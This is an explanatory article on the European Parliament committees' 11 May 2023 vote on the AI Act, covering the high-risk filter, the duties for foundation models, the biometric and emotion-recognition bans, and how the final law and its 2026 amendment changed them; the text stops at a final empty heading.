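# The European Parliament committee vote of 11 May 2023 on the AI Act

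## What did the committees vote on, and how was the text agreed?

On 11 May 2023, the European Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) jointly adopted a draft of Parliament's negotiating position on the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The vote was 84 in favour and 7 against, with 12 abstentions, according to Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The text rewrote much of a bill that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed in April 2021.

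The Commission's bill sorted AI by how dangerous its use was. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. "High-risk" systems could be sold only if their providers, the companies that develop and market them, met requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its use was listed in Annex III, which included school admissions, recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. For chatbots and deepfakes, the bill required only that people be told what they were dealing with. It left most other software alone.

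### Two committees, one report

The AI Act is partly about selling products across borders and partly about protecting people from them, so it rests on two articles of the EU treaties, one on the internal market and one on personal data. Neither committee could easily claim the bill alone, and Parliament assigned it to both, as recorded in EPRS's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The committees worked under Rule 58 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure, which applies to important matters that fall inseparably within the remit of more than one committee. Under this rule, the committees debate a single report and vote on it together.

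Each committee appointed a rapporteur, the member who leads work on a bill. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew. The other political groups appointed shadow rapporteurs to negotiate with them.

The mandate that the committees adopted on 11 May had no legal effect by itself, but it set the starting position for Parliament's negotiators. It could not bind the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, and talks with the Council could not begin until the full Parliament had endorsed it. The full Parliament did so on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary of the procedure. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final law in closed talks known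 as trilogues. The formal position that the European Parliament (2024) adopted on 13 March 2024 replaced the June 2023 amendments entirely.

The Council had adopted its own negotiating position five months earlier, on 6 December 2022. The press release reproduced as the Council of the EU's *Council of EU* (2022) has that date, and Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position on artificial intelligence legislation* places the adoption at a meeting of telecommunications ministers that day. Some sources incorrectly date it to November 2022.

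### From the draft report to the deal of 27 April

Benifei and Tudorache presented their joint draft report to the two committees on 11 May 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*, the rapporteurs wanted the broadest possible definition of AI, and they added systems intended for children and systems that political parties use to sway voters to the high-risk list. Members of the conservative European People's Party (EPP) were wary. Axel Voss warned against hindering the development of AI, and Deirdre Clune wanted some of the definitions reworked. Tudorache also told makers of general-purpose AI that they need not worry about any "regulatory burden". But after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the text of May 2023 placed duties on foundation models, the broadly trained models behind such products.

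Members then tabled their own amendments, far too many for two committees to vote on one at a time. In such cases, the political groups usually negotiate compromise amendments, each of which replaces all the separate amendments on the same articles. In spring 2023, Agence Europe still expected a committee decision on 26 April and a plenary vote on 31 May. The groups reached agreement only on Thursday 27 April, and the committee vote moved to 11 May. The agreement followed several postponements, according to Mangin's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*.

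Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the best account of the bargaining. Two weeks before the deal, negotiators had floated a ban on AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications. The others dropped it after the EPP objected. In return, the EPP had to accept a wider ban on biometric identification, which now covered searches of recorded footage as well as live surveillance, with an exception for serious crimes.

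An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that, under the deal, all groups would have to support the compromise and could not table alternative amendments. (Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* (2023) repeats the remark but attributes it to a member.) This condition was a political bargain, not a rule of procedure. It protected the concessions that each group had made in return for others. If one group could bring back its preferred wording on the day of the vote and win, the group that had made concessions to get the existing wording would have no reason to vote for the rest.

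The EPP, with its strong law-enforcement wing, secured a partial exemption. It promised not to table "key" votes, meaning votes on which its support for the whole file might depend, but remained free to seek changes to the ban on biometric searches of recordings. By the eve of the vote, this had become a separate vote on biometric identification. Benifei told Agence Europe, in *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament political groups*, that the point was not part of the compromise and that he expected a large majority for everything else. The arrangement suited both sides, as the EPP could oppose the ban without opposing the Act.

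Staff were still adjusting the wording in the last days, and the draft of the compromise amendments is dated 9 May, two days before the vote. Agence Europe listed the provisions on foundation models among the late changes, along with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the models' providers.

### The rest of the package

The committees replaced the definition of AI on which the whole law depends. The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021) had defined an AI system as software developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex, so the definition needed amending whenever the techniques changed. The new definition followed the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich industrial countries, and did not depend on any particular technique.

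A second addition, which grew out of a request Benifei made in 2022, would require organisations that use high-risk systems ("deployers") to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. Only public authorities and very large "gatekeeper" companies would have to publish the results. *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI* (2023), published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, called this distinction arbitrary. Centre-left members also obtained high-risk status for the recommender systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU.

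Finally, the committees designed a new supervisory body, the European Artificial Intelligence Office. The European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023) set it up in Brussels as an independent EU body with its own legal personality. An executive director would run its secretariat under a management board, and an advisory forum would include companies, researchers and civil society. The office would mostly advise and coordinate, supporting national authorities, mediating when they disagreed and coordinating their joint investigations. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a summary of the committee report, adds that the office would monitor foundation models and hold a regular dialogue with their developers. Fining companies remained a national matter. The drafters were not sure that this would be enough, and a recital (an explanatory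 paragraph before the articles of an EU law) raises the possibility of a full agency later.

Today's AI Office is nearly the reverse of this design. It is part of the Commission and has no independence from it, but it has real enforcement powers. Under the 2026 amendment to the Act (full text in the Future of Life Institute's copy, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the Office alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those inside very large online platforms. It can inspect premises and impose fines.

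### When is a listed system high-risk?

The Commission's bill classified every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. Under the committees' Article 6(2), a listed system is high-risk only if it poses a "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supply, a significant risk to the environment also counts, as the Greens had requested.

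Whether a risk is significant depends on its combined severity, intensity, probability and duration, and on whether it can affect one person, many people or a particular group. The text sets no threshold. A recital gives the examples of a severe harm that is unlikely to affect any one person and a mild harm that is very likely to affect a group over a long period. The Commission was to consult the AI Office, which the law would create, and issue guidelines six months before the law entered into force.

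Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and has customers in Spain and Portugal. Annex III lists the screening and filtering of job applications, so under the Commission's bill the company has to meet all the high-risk requirements. Under the committees' text it may first assess whether its tool poses a significant risk. It decides that the tool does not, because a human recruiter looks at every shortlist and an applicant with a low rank loses one interview at most. It then writes a "reasoned notification", which can be a single page, and sends it to the AI Office because it sells in more than one member state. A company active in only one country would write to the national authority. The company may start selling at once. The national authority has three months to object, and the company can contest the objection. If the company starts selling before the three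 months are up and its classification was wrong, it can be fined. If the authority does not object, the tool stays exempt from the requirements, but the authority can still step in later if the tool proves to be a risk.

The problem is that the company considers only one applicant at a time. If the software ranks people over fifty slightly lower and several hundred employers use it, the harm is slight for each application but nearly certain for the group, as in the recital's second example. The draft warns that recruitment systems may perpetuate discrimination against women, certain age groups and people with disabilities. Finding out whether this system does so requires testing it for bias and documenting the results, but the company would have to do this only once the system counts as high-risk.

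EDRi called the change "a large loophole" on the day of the vote, since developers have an incentive to understate their systems' risk. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected in *MEPs push for improvement in AI legislation to protect consumers* (2023) that developers would have too much discretion, and regretted that the committees had not pushed for outside certification. In *MEPs leave workers' rights loophole in AI Act*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) predicted that providers would admit to risks for workers but label them non-significant, which nobody can disprove before the system is in use. It added that companies would seek out the weakest supervisor.

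The last point is only partly right, because notifications for systems sold in several countries went to the AI Office, though national authorities still did the review. The main objection still holds, because a regulator with three months and one page from the provider would struggle to find a bias that the provider has not looked for.

CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a statement from a lobby group of technology companies, listed the higher threshold among the "useful improvements" to the text. But CCIA complained that the committees had otherwise extended the list of high-risk uses so far, including to recommender systems, that applications with little or no risk would face stringent requirements. DIGITALEUROPE's *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023) did not specifically discuss the threshold. The trade association found the text balanced "at first glance" and stressed that the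 way the law defines the risk of each use would greatly affect Europe's competitiveness.

One good argument for the filter, which neither association spelled out, is that the entries in Annex III describe fields of use, and a field contains trivial tools as well as dangerous ones. Software that merely converts CVs to a common format is also used in recruitment, and it is hard to see what the public gains if its maker has to run a full risk-management system. The Council had reached a similar view, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) noted that the Council's position also added a layer to the high-risk classification. Because both institutions favoured some filter, the critics had little chance of removing it in the trilogues.

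They did get a narrower one. In the final Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* page shows as it now stands, a listed system is high-risk by default. It escapes if it poses no significant risk, and the provider can claim this only where the system meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
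- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person, for instance to predict their performance at work, and software that ranks applicants on their CVs does roughly that. The company in the example would lose its argument, while the maker of the format converter would probably win.

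The negotiators dropped the notification and the three-month review, perhaps in exchange for a legal test much stricter than the committees' test. A provider that considers its listed system harmless now documents its own assessment, registers the system in an EU database and shows the documentation to any authority that asks for it. No authority has to check the assessment before the product goes on the market.

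The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change this test. Its additions to Article 6 concern only the safety components of products. It shortened the registration form for providers that exempt themselves, who no longer have to enter a summary of their grounds or the countries where they sell. It also postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation in the member states. As a result, more than three years after the committee vote, no provider has yet had to apply the filter, and the prediction that companies would use it to avoid the high-risk category remains untested.

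## What would the text have required of foundation models and generative AI?

The Commission's bill regulated AI by its intended purpose, but a large language model has no particular purpose. The same model can write poems, summarise contracts or rank job applicants. Under the bill, a company that sold the ranking tool had duties, but the company that trained the underlying model did not. Faegre Drinker's *The AI Act Progresses Ahead With Approval of Key European Parliament Committees* notes that the first draft did not cover AI without a specific purpose. The rapporteurs' draft report of 2022 left this gap open. The Council tried to close it in December 2022 by bringing "general purpose AI systems" into the Act, but left the details to a later act of the Commission.

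ChatGPT came out six days before the Council adopted that position. Over the following months, Parliament's negotiators responded with rules for the models themselves, and several political groups later claimed credit for them. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called these rules perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts.

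A draft from April 2023, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, already contained an Article 28b with most of the duties that Parliament later adopted. It went further than the adopted text in one respect, by requiring developers to run "know your business customer" checks, much as banks do. Before another firm could build on a model, the developer would have had to obtain the firm's contact details, a copy of an identity document and a written commitment to use the model lawfully. After release, the developer would have had to check random samples of customers' use of the model and report serious incidents to the authorities.

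None of this is in the adopted text. The April draft also required developers to involve independent experts in finding risks and evaluating the model, but the adopted text mentions such experts only as an example of an appropriate method. The adopted text did add a duty on energy use.

### What counted as a foundation model?

The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), which contains the version that the full Parliament endorsed on 14 June, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on "broad data at scale", designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'* reports the same definition in the committees' May text.

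The text separately defined a "general purpose AI system" as one usable in many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". GPT-4 is a foundation model, and ChatGPT is a general-purpose system built on it. Article 28b applied to the model because, according to a recital, one model can end up in countless products whose makers have no control over how it was developed. For example, a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot inspect the training data, so the drafters put the duty on the company that can. They left out models built for a narrow set of tasks, which they considered easier to interpret and therefore less unpredictable.

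The definition set no minimum size. The text defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold", but gave no figure and attached no duties to them. The planned AI Office was to set the threshold, record known runs and report on them every year.

### One chatbot under Article 28b

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a language model and wants to release it as a chatbot and sell it to other firms as a service. Article 28b would have required the company to meet seven duties before releasing the model.

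The first requirement to matter in practice is that the company use only datasets under "appropriate data governance", which means checking whether the sources are suitable, looking for bias and mitigating it. If it has copied an internet forum where most posts about women are insults, it has to notice this and mitigate it, for example by filtering the posts. It does not have to prove that the data are free of bias.

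The provider would also have had to design the model so that its use of energy and other resources could be measured and logged. A further duty to reduce energy use and waste would not have applied until technical standards existed.

Before and throughout development, the company has to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Say its testers find that the model sometimes gives wrong doses for common medicines. The company trains it to tell users to ask a pharmacist, which makes the errors rare but does not eliminate them. It then documents the remaining risk. For high-risk systems, the text requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 28b contains no such test, so only the next duty limits what the company may release.

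Under that duty, the model has to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produces an output, and corrigibility is how easily they can correct the model. The company has to demonstrate these levels through model evaluations, documented analysis and extensive testing. In 2023, nobody could explain in detail why a large language model gave a particular answer, so an "appropriate" level of interpretability could only have been modest.

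The last three duties were administrative. The company would have had to write technical documentation and instructions so that firms building on the model could meet their own obligations, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years. It would also have had to set up a quality management system, with some freedom to experiment, and register the model in a public EU database. The entry would have described the data sources, computing power, training time, internal and external test results, and any risks the company could not mitigate, with the reasons. The "GPT-4 Technical Report", which OpenAI published two months before the committee vote, omitted the model's size, training data and computing power. Article 28b would have required OpenAI to disclose at least some of this information.

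The text would not have required an authority to approve a foundation model before release. The drafters acknowledged in a recital that outside auditing of such models was still under development, so they relied on companies to assess themselves. They also said that the duties did not mean foundation models counted as high-risk systems.

### Three more duties for generative models

Because the model generates text, the company has three further duties.

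The provider would have had to make sure that people knew they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. The recital describes this duty as disclosing that an AI system generated the content, but Article 52(1), to which Article 28b refers, covers only the interaction with the system. It would not have required a label on an essay that a student got from a chatbot and handed in. A separate rule would have required labels on deepfakes, but it applied to the person using the system.

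The company must also train and design the model with "adequate safeguards" against content that breaks EU law, without prejudice to freedom of expression. The April draft referred only to "illegal content" and did not mention free expression. The change matters for chatbots because a model that refuses anything potentially unlawful would also refuse to discuss much that is lawful.

Lastly, the company would have to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its use of copyrighted training data. This would not be easy, because copyright arises automatically and needs no registration, so almost every recent text on the web is protected and there is no list to check against. The company could hardly name every work, but it could name the main collections and websites. The text did not settle whether this would be detailed enough.

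### Who was bound, and what could it cost?

Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) points out that Article 28b applied to providers and not users. The three generative duties also applied to firms that specialised someone else's model into a generative system.

The articles also bound open-source developers of foundation models. The text exempted most free and open-source AI components from the Act but not foundation models, and Article 28b expressly covered models under open licences. Yet a recital stated that publishing open-source components on an open repository does not count as placing them on the market. *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), which the digital policy group Open Future published on the day of the committee vote, concluded that it was unclear whether volunteers who upload a model would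 have to comply. In EU law a recital cannot override an article, so a cautious lawyer would have told them to comply. The volunteers might still have argued that Article 28b applied only to models made available "on the market", and that giving a model away with no business behind it is not a commercial activity.

Fines would have been capped at €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever was higher, so a company with a turnover of €3 billion would have faced a maximum of €60 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the cap would have been €10 million. A start-up earning €2 million a year could in theory have been fined five times its annual revenue, although the text required member states to take the interests of small companies into account.

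### Could anyone have complied?

In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, a June 2023 study, Stanford University researchers Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Daniel Zhang and Percy Liang drew 22 requirements from Parliament's text and kept the 12 that outsiders could assess from public information. They scored ten providers, each on one leading model, from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48 points.

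| Model | Provider | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience / Hugging Face | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 25 |
| Command | Cohere | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Stability AI | 22 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 21 |
| Jurassic-2 | AI21 Labs | 8 |
| Claude | Anthropic | 7 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | 5 |

No provider came close to full marks. Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data, reporting on energy was uneven, and hardly any explained which risks they had failed to mitigate. The researchers still thought compliance was feasible, because for most requirements at least one provider already did well. The scores measure only what companies had published, so a company that tested its model thoroughly but did not publish the results would score badly.

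The study gives some support to the law firm Fieldfisher's warning, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the text had already been law. But the Commission's bill allowed two years between the law's entry into force and its application, and much of what the Stanford researchers found missing was information the companies already had.

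Open Future found the duties too vague to follow, noting that the word "appropriate" appears six times in Article 28b. All six are in the duties on risk, data and model quality, which matter most for safety. Open Future also argued that the article treated every developer as a large company with almost unlimited resources. As a result, it said, only the biggest firms could afford to comply, and the law would protect them from open-source competitors that might otherwise break their dominance.

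The usual reply to the first objection is that EU product law normally sets general requirements and leaves the details to standards bodies, and a company that follows the standards is presumed to comply. Parliament's text extended this presumption to foundation models and required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 28b. There is also a case for keeping the requirements somewhat open. Open Future itself cited a warning, in a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, that narrow tests would turn scrutiny into a box-ticking exercise. With hindsight, though, the reply relied too heavily on standards being ready on time, since even those for high-risk systems, a more familiar kind of product, were late.

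The Stanford scores are partial evidence against the claim that the text would overburden small and open developers. The two best results went to open models, one from a research collaboration of volunteers and the other from a non-profit group, and both scored higher than Google's and OpenAI's models. But the study's 12 requirements were mostly about disclosure, which is easier for open developers. The most demanding parts of Article 28b are quality management and keeping a model safe throughout its life, and a group that has published its model can no longer control the copies. Open Future was right that these duties suit a company running a service much better than they suit volunteers.

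It proposed two tiers instead, with basic requirements for every foundation model and additional ones for models deployed at scale or sold commercially.

### How the trilogues changed the rules

The final law has two tiers, but the negotiators divided them differently, and only after the dispute over these rules had nearly prevented the Act from passing. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. France and Germany each had a national champion to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. Parliament's negotiators refused to accept a law that left out the most powerful models, and one meeting that month broke up over the issue. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks.

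Under the compromise, all providers of "general-purpose AI models", the new name for foundation models, have light documentation and transparency duties. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

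A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter (adjustable value) for each token (piece of text) in the training data. If the company in Lyon trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and stays in the lower tier. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, it would need 3.6 × 10^25 and fall in the upper tier. Computing power is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will need before they start, which would not be true of a threshold based on the number of users. However, it is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods allow developers to build equally capable models with less computing power.

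| Duty in Parliament's 2023 text | In the Act today |
|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Only for systemic risks, and only for upper-tier models |
| Check data sources for suitability and bias | No duty to check; the provider documents what checks it made |
| Reach appropriate levels of performance, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity | Dropped as a general duty; upper-tier providers must evaluate their models, attack them in tests and secure them |
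| Log and reduce energy use | No duty to reduce; the provider documents known or estimated consumption |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Kept, with an exemption for open models in the lower tier |
| Set up a quality management system | Dropped |
| Register the model in a public database | Dropped; providers notify the Commission of upper-tier models, and it publishes a list of them |
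| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Kept, as a duty on the provider of the chatbot; generated content must also carry a machine-readable mark |
| Build in safeguards against illegal content | Dropped as a general duty |
| Summarise copyrighted training data | Kept, and widened to all training content |

On the last line, the critics of 2023 clearly got what they wanted. Open Future had complained that a summary limited to copyrighted works left out personal data and everything else. The final Act requires developers, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of all the content used for training. Unlike Parliament's text, it also requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respecting rightsholders who have opted out of having their works mined for data.

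One of the dropped duties has partly returned. The Digital Omnibus on AI bans systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. It suggests measures such as refusal training and output filters. The 2023 text would have required roughly the same safeguards for all unlawful content.

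The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed and Meta refused to sign. The Commission could not impose fines for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and have them withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 50% higher than in Parliament's text, and one European authority can impose it instead of 27 national ones. Models already on the market before August 2025, including those that prompted Article 28b, the forerunner of these duties, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

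## Which biometric and emotion-recognition uses did it ban?

The Commission's 2021 bill already had a short list of bans in Article 5, one of which concerned biometrics. This ban would have stopped police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which in practice means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database as they walk past. Under three exceptions, police could still use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children; to act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in any of the 32 kinds of offence on the European arrest warrant list, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

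The bill treated other remote identification as high-risk but legal, such as a shop scanning its customers or police searching old recordings. It required only that people be told about most emotion recognition, but it listed emotion detectors for police and border guards as high-risk.

### What the committees added

The committees' main change to the Commission's proposed ban on live identification was to delete all three exceptions and the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", as shown in their report published on 22 May 2023 (European Parliament, 2023). The ban therefore covered everyone, including shops and football clubs, in any physical place open to the public, whoever owned it. It did not affect systems that check one person against one stored record, such as passport gates, because the definition excluded verification.

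The ban on later ("post") identification from recordings was new. Its exception would have let police search footage with judicial authorisation if the search was strictly necessary for a targeted investigation of a specific serious crime that had already taken place. The text defined serious crimes by reference to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lists areas such as terrorism, human trafficking, sexual exploitation, drug trafficking and organised crime. Murder is not on the list, so on a strict reading police could not have used the exception to search a station's recordings for a suspect in a murder unconnected to the listed crimes. It is hard to believe that the drafters intended this.

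A third ban covered systems that use people's bodies or behaviour to sort them by "sensitive or protected attributes". Parliament's examples included gender, race, citizenship status, religion and political orientation. An advertising screen that showed either a perfume or a razor based on the viewer's apparent sex would probably have been illegal. The only exception was for approved therapeutic uses with the person's consent.

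The committees voted to ban predictive policing systems that assess a person's risk of offending, or predict offences, based on profiling, personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour. The ban extended to groups and to administrative offences, so it could have covered software that scores welfare claimants for likely fraud as well as software that scores former prisoners. A burglary map based only on the times and places of reported break-ins would probably have stayed legal because it profiles nobody.

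The text banned AI systems that create or expand face databases through "untargeted scraping" of the internet or CCTV footage. The ban was aimed at companies such as Clearview AI, an American firm that collected billions of photographs from the web and sells police a search engine for faces. It did not cover collecting pictures of one named suspect, because that is targeted.

Finally, the committees banned systems that infer emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. Call-centre software that judges whether employees sound friendly enough would have been illegal, but the same software could still have analysed customers, as a high-risk system. In a recital, the committees doubted that anyone can reliably read emotions from faces, voices or pulse rates, since people express them differently across cultures and situations. That objection applies to the technology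 everywhere, but the four areas differ from others because an employee, a pupil, a suspect or a traveller at a border can hardly refuse.

The committees defined an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions, thoughts, states of mind or intentions", but the ban mentioned only emotions. Lie detectors at borders are meant to detect an intention to deceive, and the committees left polygraphs on the high-risk list instead of banning them.

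They also widened two older bans that have little to do with biometrics. The ban on social scoring, which the Commission had limited to public authorities, now applied to companies too, and the ban on subliminal manipulation also covered deliberately deceptive techniques.

### A missing child under three texts

A nine-year-old girl disappears at Turin's main railway station. The police have a recent photograph of her and access to the station's cameras, and they want to use facial recognition software to look for her in the crowd.

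Under the Commission's bill they could have done this if Italy had passed a law allowing it. They would normally have needed permission from a judge or an independent authority first, but in an emergency they could have started at once and asked for it during or after the search. They would also have had to limit how long they searched, where, and for whom.

Under the committees' text, police looking for a missing girl could not have used real-time face recognition. They could have shown her photograph to staff and watched the footage themselves. Running the afternoon's recordings through face recognition would have required a judge's authorisation and a crime on the EU treaty's list. If she had wandered off, there would have been no crime. Abduction is not on the list, so even if a witness had seen a stranger pull her into a car, the police would have needed grounds to suspect trafficking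 or sexual exploitation. They could not have avoided the ban by waiting a few minutes and calling the footage a recording, because the definition of "real-time" included limited delays to prevent this.

The final Act allows the live search again. Its exception covers missing persons whether or not anyone suspects a crime, which is wider than the Commission's wording, but its conditions are stricter. Italy still needs a national law, and the police have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. In an emergency they may begin without authorisation but have to request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results.

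### The vote that the EPP lost

The EPP wanted to restore the police exceptions, and the April deal had left it free to argue for them. The committees therefore voted separately on biometric identification on 11 May, and the ban survived. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* gives the result as 58 in favour, 10 against and 36 abstentions, a larger majority than the rapporteurs had expected. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, took part in the vote, and the European Pirates' press release of the same day gives 57:36:10, which in the usual order means 57 in favour, 36 against and 10 abstentions.

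The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists only the final vote on the whole text, so it does not settle which count is right, but it does show 29 EPP members voting. If only ten members across all groups had opposed the ban, at least 19 of those 29 would not have voted against it, on the one point where their group had insisted on keeping its freedom. The four groups that supported the ban (S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left) had 57 members in the same roll call. That matches Breyer's figure for votes in favour, although it would be surprising if all of them had voted with their group. Breyer's numbers also add up to 103, the announced total for the final vote, while Agence Europe's add up to 104. The most likely explanation is that Agence Europe swapped the votes against and the abstentions, but this is an inference, and it leaves open whether 57 or 58 members voted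 in favour.

Agence Europe later described the vote as the rejection of an EPP amendment, but a majority in favour fits better with a vote on the ban itself.

### Should the police have had exceptions?

On the morning of the vote, Axel Voss argued in the EPP Group's *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023) that police should keep biometric recognition for finding victims such as missing children, preventing imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, and criminal investigations. The first two uses cover emergencies in which a delay can be fatal. The third is much broader, since police investigate crimes every day.

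AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation that works on missing children, argued that these cases are urgent, citing research in which 76% of abducted children who were found dead had been murdered within three hours. The figure supports acting quickly in abductions by dangerous strangers, but it covers only cases in which the child died. The foundation also said that more than 250,000 children are reported missing in the EU each year. That is almost 700 a day, and if every report justified a live search, cameras somewhere in Europe would be scanning crowds all the time.

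In *Historic vote*, Breyer (2023) similarly argued that the proposed exceptions would in effect remove the ban, because a camera can find one person only by scanning everyone who passes, and many people are always wanted on a judicial warrant. Breyer added that such systems discriminate against minorities, discourage people from standing up for their rights, have never prevented a terrorist attack, and produce false alarms at rates "as high as 99%".

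Software can produce that last figure even when it judges almost everyone correctly. Suppose 100,000 people pass through the station in a day, one of them is the missing girl, and the software wrongly flags one face in a thousand. It raises about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one, so about 99% of the alarms are false, although it judged 99.9% of the passers-by correctly. Officers looking for one child can check 100 photographs in an afternoon. But with a long list of suspects and cameras in every large station, the same error rate would mean police stopping innocent people every day.

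Breyer's argument is therefore strongest against the exception for suspects and weakest against a short search for a particular child, and the reverse is true of Voss's. A time-limited exception for missing children in immediate danger would have addressed much of both arguments, but neither side was proposing one in May.

### Were migrants left out?

EDRi welcomed the new bans but complained that members had "stopped short of protecting the rights of migrants". After the June vote, the digital rights group Access Now made the same complaint in *Historic vote in the European Parliament*, where its analyst Caterina Rodelli accused Parliament of drawing a line between "the haves and the have nots". Campaigners had wanted bans on systems that score individual travellers or asylum seekers as risks, and on forecasts that authorities could use to stop people before they reach a border. The committees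 classed these systems as high-risk instead.

EMN Belgium's *Vote in the European Parliament on the AI Act endorsed important protections* gives a more favourable reading, citing the bans and the longer high-risk list. Both readings were fair in May 2023, because the text did ban emotion recognition in border management. But no other ban named borders, and negotiators later removed this one.

### The second attempt in June

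The EPP tried again before the plenary vote, with amendments that would have restored exceptions like the Commission's. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported that this surprised the other groups, which thought the EPP had accepted searches of recordings as its share of the compromise. The European Conservative reported that the EPP claimed the deal allowed new amendments and that the other groups disputed this. In the debate, Geoffroy Didier of the EPP accused them of refusing to use AI "to protect children, catch criminals and protect us from terrorism". Petar Vitanov of S&D replied that people who wanted to hide would succeed and innocent people would suffer.

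Parliament rejected all the EPP's amendments on the subject on 14 June. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) reports 335 votes for the ban and 235 against. An EPP recital on the benefits of live identification in extraordinary cases lost by 233 to 327. The vote on amendment 801, which concerned missing children, was much closer, with 268 in favour, 300 against and 48 abstentions, according to AMBER Alert Europe. The amendment would have passed if 17 opponents had voted for it.

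These results probably come from different votes. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023), which lists that day's votes, has separate entries for amendment 801 and for amendments 220 to 223, with which the committees had deleted the Commission's exceptions. The 335 votes were probably for amendments 220 to 223. If so, dozens of members supported using live cameras to find missing children but not restoring all the exceptions.

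Parliament also declined to go further than the committees. Breyer and others had proposed banning AI that remotely detects, monitors or analyses people's behaviour in public, for instance to report someone who loiters. Such systems do not identify anyone, so the other bans did not cover them. The proposal failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions. Its wording was very broad and might also have covered software that alerts a station manager when a platform is overcrowded.

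### What the final law narrowed

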